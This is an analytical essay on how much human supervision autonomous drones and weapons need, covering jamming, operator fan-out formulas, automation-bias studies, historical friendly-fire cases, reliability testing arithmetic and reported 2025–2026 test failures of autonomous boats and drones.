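Autonomy can also keep an attack going while making it less accurate, so getting through jamming is a poor measure of success when it matters what the drone hits. On 2 December 2026, Russian drones killed at least nine people in Kyiv. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reported an explanation from Beskrestnov, now an adviser to Ukraine's president. He wrote that jamming had stopped the Shaheds (long-range attack drones) that depend on GPS or radio control, and that those with autonomous guidance were therefore hitting the city practically "at random". This is one official's explanation on the day of an attack,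 and "autonomous guidance" may mean only navigation.

### Keeping the link, or waiting for it

Forces can also build links that are harder to jam. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable behind them, so there is no radio signal to block and the pilot can watch and decide until impact. They now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). But the cable's weight limits the explosives a drone can carry and shortens its flight. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while an ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

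At longer range, crews can use satellites, but this makes them dependent on the satellite service. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes Ukraine's Zozulia, a heavy one-way attack drone that receives commands over satellite internet from a control room that can be anywhere in the country. *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that outages were putting Ukraine's recent gains in air defence at risk.

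Russia has fitted its long-range drones with cameras and mesh networks, in which each drone relays signals for the others. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) described these drones striking Kyiv with precision in October. Six weeks later, Beskrestnov said that Ukraine had protected the city against radio-controlled Shaheds. If so, even a very good link may not stay good for long. However, *Eyewitness to war* (Schwennesen) found that interference with control links had not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, although their video links remained vulnerable.

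If the link fails before anyone has approved a target, the drone can fly home or circle until contact returns. The delay does little harm if the target will still be there tomorrow, but it is a serious problem if the enemy can jam a whole sector for days, because a jammer would then protect everything around it.

Ukraine's stated policy requires a human to make any decision to strike, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a news agency report. That rule appears to be under pressure. In August, Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a reported test in which ten drones cut their own communications, searched for targets and struck them with no human input into the final decision. The claim comes from one figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, so it is weak evidence of what the army does.

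### When there are only seconds

The speed argument depends on how fast the threats are and how many arrive together. Suppose a radar detects an attack drone three kilometres away, flying at 180 kilometres an hour. The drone covers 50 metres a second, so the defenders have a minute, less the time their interceptor needs to reach it. That is enough for an operator to assess one drone and decide whether to shoot it down. If 20 drones arrive together, the same operator has at most three seconds for each. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second, detected 20 kilometres away, leaves 20 seconds in total.

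More operators or earlier warning would help against the drones. Extra operators would make little difference against the missile, because even one decision uses much of the available time.

Anduril uses the argument about massed drones to sell Lattice for air defence. In a press release carried in Joint Forces News' *Anduril Selected for US Army IBCS-M Programme*, the company warns that small drones can attack by the hundreds, "striking before human decision loops close". The US Army had already chosen Anduril in October 2025, after a competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that directs weapons at incoming targets (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). The following month, DefenseScoop (2025) reported Anduril's statement that Lattice would provide this software, which will be part of the Integrated Battle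 Command System Maneuver (IBCS-M), the Army's command system for counter-drone units. Anduril says this will let one operator manage several threats at once.

The Army tested IBCS-M at Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise held from 30 April to 19 May 2026 at Pabradė, Lithuania, about 30 kilometres from Belarus. An American cavalry squadron led it, with US air defenders and British paratroopers. According to *Defeating the swarm* (Elliott, 2026), they tested more than 50 industry products, including radars, jammers, interceptors and ground robots, against a live opposing force. *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* (Scher, 2026) reports that more than 20 counter-drone systems were assessed under new common standards so that other services could use the data.

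Neither Army article names Lattice. Anduril says that Lattice connected more than 30 sensors and weapons and that the exercise ended with live interceptions, according to *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*, a critical article in the Columbus Free Press.

These accounts provide little evidence on whether human approval is too slow. The Army published both articles before the exercise ended, and they include no interception rates, reaction times or details of who approved each shot. The Army was also looking for faults. Major Jared Whitaker, who led the technical assessment, said "in some ways failure is still success", because manufacturers could fix problems before soldiers received the equipment.

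The Columbus Free Press article objects that human authorization could become a "procedural checkbox" on a decision the software has already made. That objection is fair when a person has only three seconds per target. Instead of rushing approvals, a defending officer can clear a block of airspace of friendly aircraft and then allow the system to fire at small drones inside it for a set period. This is again approval before launch, and it is easier to justify here than in a ground attack because an attack drone has nobody on board and a mistaken shot will usually destroy only a machine.

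Letting a system fire at drones by itself is usually justified, but not always. Friendly and enemy drones shared the sky at Pabradė, falling wreckage can hit people below, and a helicopter may stray into the area. A sensible limit would be to let the system fire by itself at small drones and require a person's approval for anything large enough to carry people.

Ukraine seems to have kept more human control than the speed argument would suggest. According to 24 Канал, its defence ministry says it has technology to automate up to 95 percent of the process of intercepting a drone, with the operator only choosing the target. It isn't clear what the percentage measures, but software can do nearly all the work of an interception while a person still picks the target, at least when the drones are slow and few enough.

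These arguments don't transfer easily to attacks on people. A defender has to respond when the missile arrives, whereas an attacker can often wait for a better view. Some targets disappear within minutes, but if the communications link works, that is enough time for a person to decide. Lattice can handle both air defence and strike missions, so a force that lets it fire automatically at drones would need a separate setting for targets on the ground. Fast automatic responses may also affect the risk of escalation, even when each shot is justified.

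### When there are more drones than pilots

The manpower argument is most urgent for Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia. CSIS found in interviews there that the main aim of Ukraine's military technology is to take soldiers out of direct combat. In December 2024, near Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled all the machines remotely, so operators still made the decisions, and the attack probably needed a lot of them.

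Autonomy can ease that shortage in two ways. First, it can make drones easier to fly. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day, so a unit needs fewer expert pilots. With this kind of autonomy, a person still chooses the target. Second, it can let each operator handle more drones at once, which Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics gives as a reason for automation. The operator then has less attention for each drone as more are added.

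The need for the second approach depends on how many drones are in the air at the same moment, so large totals can overstate it. Ten thousand Hornets in three months is about 110 a day, and individual crews spread across a long front could launch and watch that many.

The Pentagon is planning for very large numbers of unmanned systems. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to expand the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the US military. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, the command will have some of the powers of a separate service because Hegseth thinks the existing purchasing system is too slow.

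Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to set the command up. Its name comes from the battle of 1415, in which English longbows beat a larger French army, and Hegseth compared the longbow to cheap drones that defeat expensive weapons. A memo of 30 November set the schedule, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported:

| Deadline | Step |
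|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the powers the command needs |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Congress must authorize a new command of this kind. If it doesn't, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, so the Pentagon evidently intends to go ahead with at least part of the plan.

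The command's approved mission commits it to quantity. The mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the drones it loses. Neither the mission statement nor the word "autonomous" in the command's name specifies who would approve an engagement. The instruction on robotics careers suggests that the Pentagon expects to need many more specialists as well as more machines.

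The number of operators a force needs depends on how many drones each one can supervise. Ten thousand drones in the air at once would need 2,000 operators if each supervised five, or 200 if each supervised fifty, before allowing for shifts.

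## How many unmanned systems can one operator supervise?

Trials give some support to both ratios, five and fifty drones per operator. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study, most of the professional drone pilots thought five was a realistic number for real flights. In a 2021 US military exercise, one person at a time directed about 100 robots, according to *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023). The pilots watched individual drones and took over when one got into trouble, while the swarm commanders relied heavily on group manoeuvres planned beforehand. Nobody in either trial had to judge whether a real target was lawful to attack.

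Too many drones can stop an operator from catching errors, but so can too little time, too much trust in the software, or boredom.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of unmanned systems one operator can manage effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, which they call interaction effort, is roughly how long the operator needs to bring the performance back up. Together these make one cycle, and the robot takes up the operator's attention for the interaction part of it. Fan-out is the whole cycle divided by that part:

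Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone flies well for 120 seconds after each instruction and then needs 20 seconds of attention. The operator can give six other drones 20 seconds each before the first one needs attention again. The formula gives 120 ÷ 20 + 1, or seven drones.

Longer neglect times don't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be left alone for longer if it moves more slowly, because it takes longer to reach an obstacle. A very capable robot might need such elaborate instructions that the operator saves no time. Each extra robot also gives the operator more to remember, which lengthens every interaction. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the same idea of neglect in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to work out how an operator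 could use free time to manage a team of robots.

The basic formula also assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

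If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds, the answer falls to 120 ÷ 40 + 1, or four.

Even without any waiting, seven drones would keep the operator busy for the entire 140-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each drone takes up about 14 percent of the operator's time, so a fifth would take the operator just past 70 percent.

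Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, nine of them serving or trainee officers. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences, in two half-hour sessions, with one of four levels of help from software. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds, the same window as in the hypothetical patrol over the hills. Adding the measured waiting times cut the predicted capacity by 36 percent for the group with the veto, the smallest reduction, and by up to 67 percent for the other groups.

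Most of the waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them. These lapses averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones waiting in a queue. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a danger zone. The people whose software recommended schedule changes struggled most in the busier session, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule. With only three people in each group, the percentages are rough. The delays measure how slowly people noticed problems with a flight, not whether they would veto a strike on the wrong target.

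Fan-out has a similar limitation, because a drone counts as doing well as long as its performance stays above the threshold. A drone that has mistaken a logging truck for a rocket launcher may be flying perfectly and approaching the truck fast, so nothing prompts the operator to look. Olsen and Goodrich give a milder example, a robot that moves quickly towards its goal but into a dead end.

### When approvals pile up

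Fan-out is calculated from averages, but targets can appear in bursts. Suppose an operator receives 30 requests to approve a strike in an hour, and each needs 10 seconds of attention. They take five minutes in total. If all 30 arrive over two minutes, however, the operator can handle only 12 in that time, and clearing the other 18 takes three more minutes.

Weapons that wait for approval may lose some of those 18 targets, but if they fire by default, they will attack most of the targets without the operator having checked them. With a 30-second countdown and a new request every four seconds, the countdown for the fifth target would run out before the operator had finished checking it.

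Three operators working in parallel could keep up. One operator could also keep up by spending four seconds on each request instead of ten. Spending less time on each request requires no extra staff or rule change, so a busy unit could easily start doing it without deciding to.

### Why people stop noticing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. An operator makes an error of commission by approving a strike because the software recommends it, even though the video shows a bus. Doing nothing because no alarm sounded is an error of omission.

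Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. Automation that relieves an overloaded operator can therefore leave them bored and make it harder to maintain vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention when little is happening.

Better software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system were wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator reviewed 50 a day, the operator would encounter a mistake about once every 20 days and would have to catch it after hundreds of checks that found nothing.

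Situational awareness means seeing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Xu and colleagues measured all three while six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a headset that displayed a miniature model of the city. Three times in each seven-minute session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions, such as why a drone had stopped. With five drones, the pilots averaged 0.86 out of 1 for awareness of the drones' status. The average fell to 0.63 with ten drones and 0.61 with fifteen, while the pilots rated their own workload higher.

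Larger groups of drones also did more work. Five drones covered about 198 inspection points in total, ten covered 382, and fifteen covered 482. A commander who looked only at output would choose fifteen, even though the operator had a much poorer idea of what the drones were doing at that number. One pilot called ten drones "pushing it" and would fly fifteen only in a simulator. Six pilots are too few to draw firm conclusions from the difference in awareness between ten and fifteen drones, but the drop after five is large.

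Sudden changes in the number of drones can also make operators less accurate. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people recruited online watched a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones and tried to name the colour of the one drone that vanished in each. Adding two or four drones from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight lowered it. Real software could report a missing drone automatically, so the task is only a rough measure of attention. Still, a platform that gives an operator another unit's drones mid-mission could cause a similar jump. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one swarm size that every operator can manage, because the limit varies so much with the task and the interface.

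### Do people trust AI advice about targets?

Experiments conflict on whether people overtrust AI advice. In two simulated drone-strike experiments with 558 participants, researchers found consistent "overtrust", the Houston Herald reported. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found the opposite among 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The study tested them with a replica of an AI system that the military uses for targeting, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

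Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but adds that a single study should be treated with caution. The study compared trust in the two sources, so participants could have trusted the software too much even if they trusted it less than the officers.

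Kahn and colleagues tested more directly whether people go along with a wrong answer. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to classify pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds the cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022.

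In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to determine the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials and the public in 9.0 percent, including trials in which the AI was right. The researchers' adjusted estimates are that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. The cadets had also done better in practice rounds, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for that.

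The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing" as when they were told it was still being tested. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but a description that overstates the testing could make a careful operator less careful.

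*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Differences between participants may explain much of this disagreement. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found weaker bias or none. Trained officers are therefore probably better at checking automated advice than the results from online workers suggest.

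This evidence does not show how well an officer would check a target after checking hundreds of others that week. Reports from Gaza described operators approving suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds, according to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a reader quoted on Schneier on Security. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, so the evidence from real operations is disputed.

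Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the West Point experiment also leaves out errors of omission. Those are the errors that matter most in the autonomy-forward posture, which relies on the operator to step in unprompted.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people rejecting good software. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and the crew overrode it.

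The official American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower version. The data Aegis recorded showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had only a few minutes to decide. The investigation concluded that stress and an unconscious tendency to bend the data to fit the crew's expectations may have played a major part.

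During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two, and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet's identification signal probably wasn't working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

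The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, so a rare misclassification was much more likely to involve a friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

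Telling crews to trust their software more might have helped on the Vincennes, but it would not have saved the Tornado. Giving each operator fewer targets wouldn't have been enough either, because each crew misjudged a single aircraft. Both crews needed more time and an independent way to check their beliefs. The Patriot case is the stronger argument for human supervision because a pause would probably have saved the Tornado, although the crew had the chance to pause and didn't.

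These cases show that including a person in the decision is not enough by itself to prevent wrong shots. They don't show how often supervision works, because accident inquiries leave out the wrong shots that crews stopped.

### Raising the limit

Grouping drones is the most promising way to let one operator direct more of them. The 2021 exercise that Adams and colleagues describe took place at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, under a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and could order a whole group to search a building or surround an area, and software chose suitable robots and planned their routes. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who chooses a play and makes small adjustments.

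An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload every few seconds, using data from sensors on their bodies. It classified only 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload. However, there were just two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so an ordinary soldier would probably manage fewer robots.

The exercise also made targets unusually easy to identify. Robots read coded tags on walls and boxes that represented enemies, civilians and bombs, so the commander never had to decide whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a shovel. The exercise is good evidence that one person can task 100 robots, but it barely tests whether that person can also judge what the robots find.

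Other claims have less evidence behind them. *Mission-Centric Autonomy* (Zoldi) describes an industry panel where a University of North Dakota researcher discussed simpler tablets, augmented reality and voice control that could let one soldier command dozens of systems, but it gives no test results. *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) proposes an interface for controlling several drones, but says that small units in sustained operations typically still use one operator per drone.

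More on-screen help can hinder operators, as it did those in Cummings and Mitchell's study who became absorbed in their schedules. The pilots in the building-inspection study made the more modest request to plan routes before take-off and control drones in groups, such as all those inspecting the same building.

Explanations are harder to assess. More detail made Israeli personnel as willing to act on the software's information as on an officer's, but this was an improvement only if the software's information was as good as the officer's. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A useful display would give the operator both reasons to agree with the software and a way to check it, such as a second camera view.

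Training probably helps too. The cadets' lower error rate is consistent with that, although other differences between the groups could also explain it. The Patriot case suggests that crews need to practise with false alarms, including ones the software presents as certain, because months of correct recommendations won't prepare them for a wrong one.

Grouping approvals could also shorten the queue, but it saves time without weakening the review only when one check is valid for every target in the group. If the 30 requests came as five groups of six, the operator would have 24 seconds for each group. That could be plenty for six attack drones flying in formation over the sea. Six vehicles parked in different streets would need separate checks, and the operator would have four seconds for each, the same as without grouping.

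### Moving drones and approving strikes

One trained person can probably watch about five drones closely and can direct many more through group plans. How many strikes that person can approve is a separate question, because approving force is different work from supervising movement.

A drone that chooses a bad route can usually hover, turn back or fly home while its operator deals with something else. Unless the drone crashes into someone, the worst result is a lost drone, and often the mistake only wastes time. The operator's work grows with the number of drones, and software can take over most of it.

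Approving the use of force takes more work when there are more possible targets or they are harder to judge. A hundred drones over open ocean might find two possible targets in an hour, while three drones over a town might find thirty in two minutes. The approver needs time to look at each one, and can't undo a strike. Ratios of drones to operators, including the ones vendors advertise, don't measure this workload.

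A force therefore needs two staffing figures, one for flying drones and one for approving targets. It can also split the jobs, so that one person manages the drones and another only examines targets. This would remove one cause of the lapses that Cummings and Mitchell measured, since the person judging a target wouldn't also be rerouting aircraft.

The second figure could be large. To illustrate how AI changes the pace, Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking a day's targets takes 25 hours and requires four officers working eight-hour shifts. If one officer spent only ten seconds on each target, he or she could approve all 50 in less than nine minutes, and every strike would still have a human approval on file.

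## How reliable must autonomy be before oversight is loosened?

The harm a ten-second approval can do depends on how often the software is wrong, so a force that wants to loosen oversight needs to know its software's error rate. Supporters of autonomy-forward platforms assume that testing can put a limit on that rate before anyone relies on the machine. Supporters of human supervision assume that some errors will appear only in the field, in situations no tester thought of, and that a person has to be there to catch them. The AI company Anthropic took a similar view in 2026, when it objected that current AI models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

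Pentagon policy draws on both. The Department of Defense directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon before it enters service, and monitoring to continue afterwards. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", for which the directive gives no number. It distinguishes these levels from the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would pose no risk.

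### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a drone's software completes 300 test engagements without attacking anything it shouldn't. Under the statistical rule of three, n independent trials with no failures give 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n, or 1 percent in this case.

The rule comes from asking how bad the software could be and still get through the test. If the chance of a wrongful engagement is p each time, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the test hasn't ruled out:

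(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n when p is small

If a system completes 300 trials without a wrongful engagement, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its rate of wrongful engagements is below about 1 percent, or ten in 1,000 uses. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes 30,000. A single wrongful engagement in the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

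Firing 30,000 missiles to test a targeting program is impractical, so most of the trials have to be simulated, and the results are only as good as the simulation.

### The conditions behind a success rate

The rule of three also assumes the trials resemble later use. Software that recognises rocket launchers in open desert may do much worse in wooded hills, where branches hide half of each vehicle. Jamming can degrade its video feed, and an enemy can build decoys. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky relays the company's account that electronic interference early in the war in Ukraine left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent.

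The mix of objects in the area also matters, as it did for the Patriot batteries in Iraq. If software correctly classifies 99 percent of launchers and 99 percent of lorries, then on a test range with equal numbers of each, 99 percent of the vehicles it identifies as launchers will be launchers. In a valley with ten launchers and 1,000 lorries, the same software with the same accuracy would identify about ten of each as launchers, so about half of its proposed targets would be lorries.

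Enemies also adapt. Once they work out which features the software looks for, they can hide those features or put them on something else, perhaps a civilian vehicle. A success rate measured last month may no longer hold if the enemy has since changed its behavior. The directive therefore calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries", and its definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys. Under this definition, a weapon that attacks a decoy has failed even if its software worked as intended.

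Software updates cause a similar problem, because 300 clean trials of one version are weaker evidence about the next. Under the directive, testers must check that a change hasn't degraded critical safety features, and the Pentagon's test director can order extra tests of any new operating state. These checks are sensible, but they make it harder to update drones every few weeks, as both sides in Ukraine do to keep up with each other's jamming. A force could limit retesting by deciding in advance which changes, such as a new set of target images, return the weapon to human approval until it has built up a new record.

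### When every drone has the same fault

Suppose 1,000 drones each make one attack a day, with an average error rate of 1 percent. If their errors are independent, about ten drones attack the wrong target each day, in different places. But if all the errors come from one shared fault, which a particular kind of haze triggers on one day in 100, then all 1,000 drones attack the wrong target on that day and could cause a massacre. The average error rate is the same in both cases.

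Shared faults are also easier for testers to miss. Three hundred flights in clear weather might reveal a random error, but they would not reveal a fault that appears only in haze, since they all test the same condition and so amount to a single trial for that fault.

A General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. The YFQ-42A is one of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Other jets in the fleet with the same software and a similar load could presumably have made the same error. The company stopped flying the type for about six weeks while it corrected the software.

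Once someone finds a fault shared by every aircraft, one correction can repair them all, whereas an army can't retrain all its soldiers overnight to drop a bad habit. Until it is found, the shared fault is more dangerous than the habit.

The Air Force tries to contain such faults by separating the software that keeps a jet flying from the software that runs its mission. Contractors can then frequently update the mission software without endangering the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Although this protects against crashes, a bad update could still cause every jet that receives it to select the wrong target.

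Human supervision can limit the damage from a fault that all the drones share if their attacks are spread out over time. An operator who sees the first two drones dive at lorries can recall the other 998, but not if all of them dive at once. Even an autonomy-forward force would get some of this protection by launching in waves.

### What a reviewer adds

The value of a human check depends on how many of the machine's errors the reviewer catches:

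Wrongful engagements = proposed engagements × machine error rate × share of errors missed

If software proposes 1,000 engagements and 2 percent are wrong, there are 20 errors. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of them leaves four, but one who catches only 20 percent leaves 16, which isn't much better than having no reviewer.

| Machine error rate | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Wrongful engagements per 1,000 proposals |
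|---|---|---|
| 2% | No reviewer | 20 |
| 2% | 20% | 16 |
| 2% | 80% | 4 |
| 1% | 40% | 6 |
| 0.4% | No reviewer | 4 |

How reliable a machine must be before it can work alone therefore depends on the reviewer it would replace. The software must cut its own error rate from 2 percent to 0.4 percent to match the careful reviewer, and establishing that would take 750 clean trials. An error rate of 1.6 percent is enough to match the careless one, and fewer than 200 clean trials would establish it. A force with hurried reviewers could use this arithmetic to justify removing them, but the force could instead give them more time.

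Better software can lead to more wrongful engagements. In the fourth row, the machine's error rate has halved, but the reviewer has come to trust it and now catches only 40 percent of its mistakes, so wrongful engagements rise from four to six. The size of that drop in attention is invented, though automation bias makes some drop plausible.

Careless review can also make the software look better than it is. A force might decide to loosen oversight after counting how often its reviewers overruled the machine. In the example, the careful reviewer would have overruled 16 errors and the careless one only four. Someone reading the careless reviewer's log would put the software's error rate at 0.4 percent, when it was actually 2 percent. To avoid this, a second team could recheck a random sample of approved strikes, or the force could slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers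 approve.

The formula leaves out the correct strikes that a reviewer stops. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 980 correct proposals, 49 real targets escape. That may be acceptable when the alternative is hitting civilians, but it is serious when the target is a missile approaching a ship. The formula also assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch. A decoy that fools the software may also fool a person looking at the same video.

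### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

Public tests show much more about whether these machines move as intended than about whether they choose the right targets. None of the tests below produced a rate of wrongful engagements.

In July 2025, the US Navy held a test off California to show off its best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit it from the side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos, reported that the two came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

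A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. A company that tests only its own product can miss such faults. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. Two of Reuters' sources said that after the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. An L3Harris executive said the company stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

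In May 2025, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's Lattice also went into idle automatically because they weren't following their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Anduril replied that several boats needed a tow to shore because of a software fault, which was fixed before testing resumed. This was probably the same incident. Stopping is a sensible default for a malfunctioning boat, and much better than carrying on at speed. But the boat that stalled in the Navy's July test became an obstacle for the one behind it, so even a cautious default needs testing with other boats nearby.

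Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in November 2025 during Air Force tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, one after an uncontrolled fall from 2.4 kilometres. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the crashes were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. The spokesperson didn't give the results of those flights, and Reuters couldn't establish how many had failed. Even if the two crashes were the only failures in 300 tests, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2 percent.

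The company's longer reply is franker than most corporate statements. Anduril admits "We do fail … a lot" and argues that failing early is how engineers improve a design. It cites an Altius trial in which a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously; the drone flew successfully two days later. Anduril also discusses the Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter that spun out of control during US Army training in Germany in January 2025. After a fix, soldiers used it in the exercise. A brigade of the 10th Mountain Division later flew it on nearly 400 sorties and, by Anduril's account, was "300 percent more" effective against its opponents than units without it. Chomsky doesn't define that measure. The comparison is also between having a drone and not having one, which doesn't help a commander decide how closely to supervise it.

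Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people and found a gap between Anduril's claims of "battlefield readiness" and how some of its drones performed, according to Semafor. Anduril responds that it sent engineers to work beside Ukrainian units and redesigned the Ghost as a result, and that the new version met US government standards for resisting electronic warfare. The two accounts may both be right, since they describe different versions of the aircraft.

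The safety record of Shield AI's V-BAT depends heavily on which crashes are counted. *Drone crashes and severed fingers* (Jeans, June 2026) reported that crashes in testing and training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's own fleet over 18 months. Shield AI didn't comment on those crashes, but said that its customers had suffered only ten "operational mishaps" since early 2025 and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. The count of test and training crashes probably overstates the risk in normal use, because test crews push aircraft harder than customers do, while the count of customer mishaps leaves out most of the known crashes. Neither count gives a failure rate, because the number of flights wasn't reported for either.

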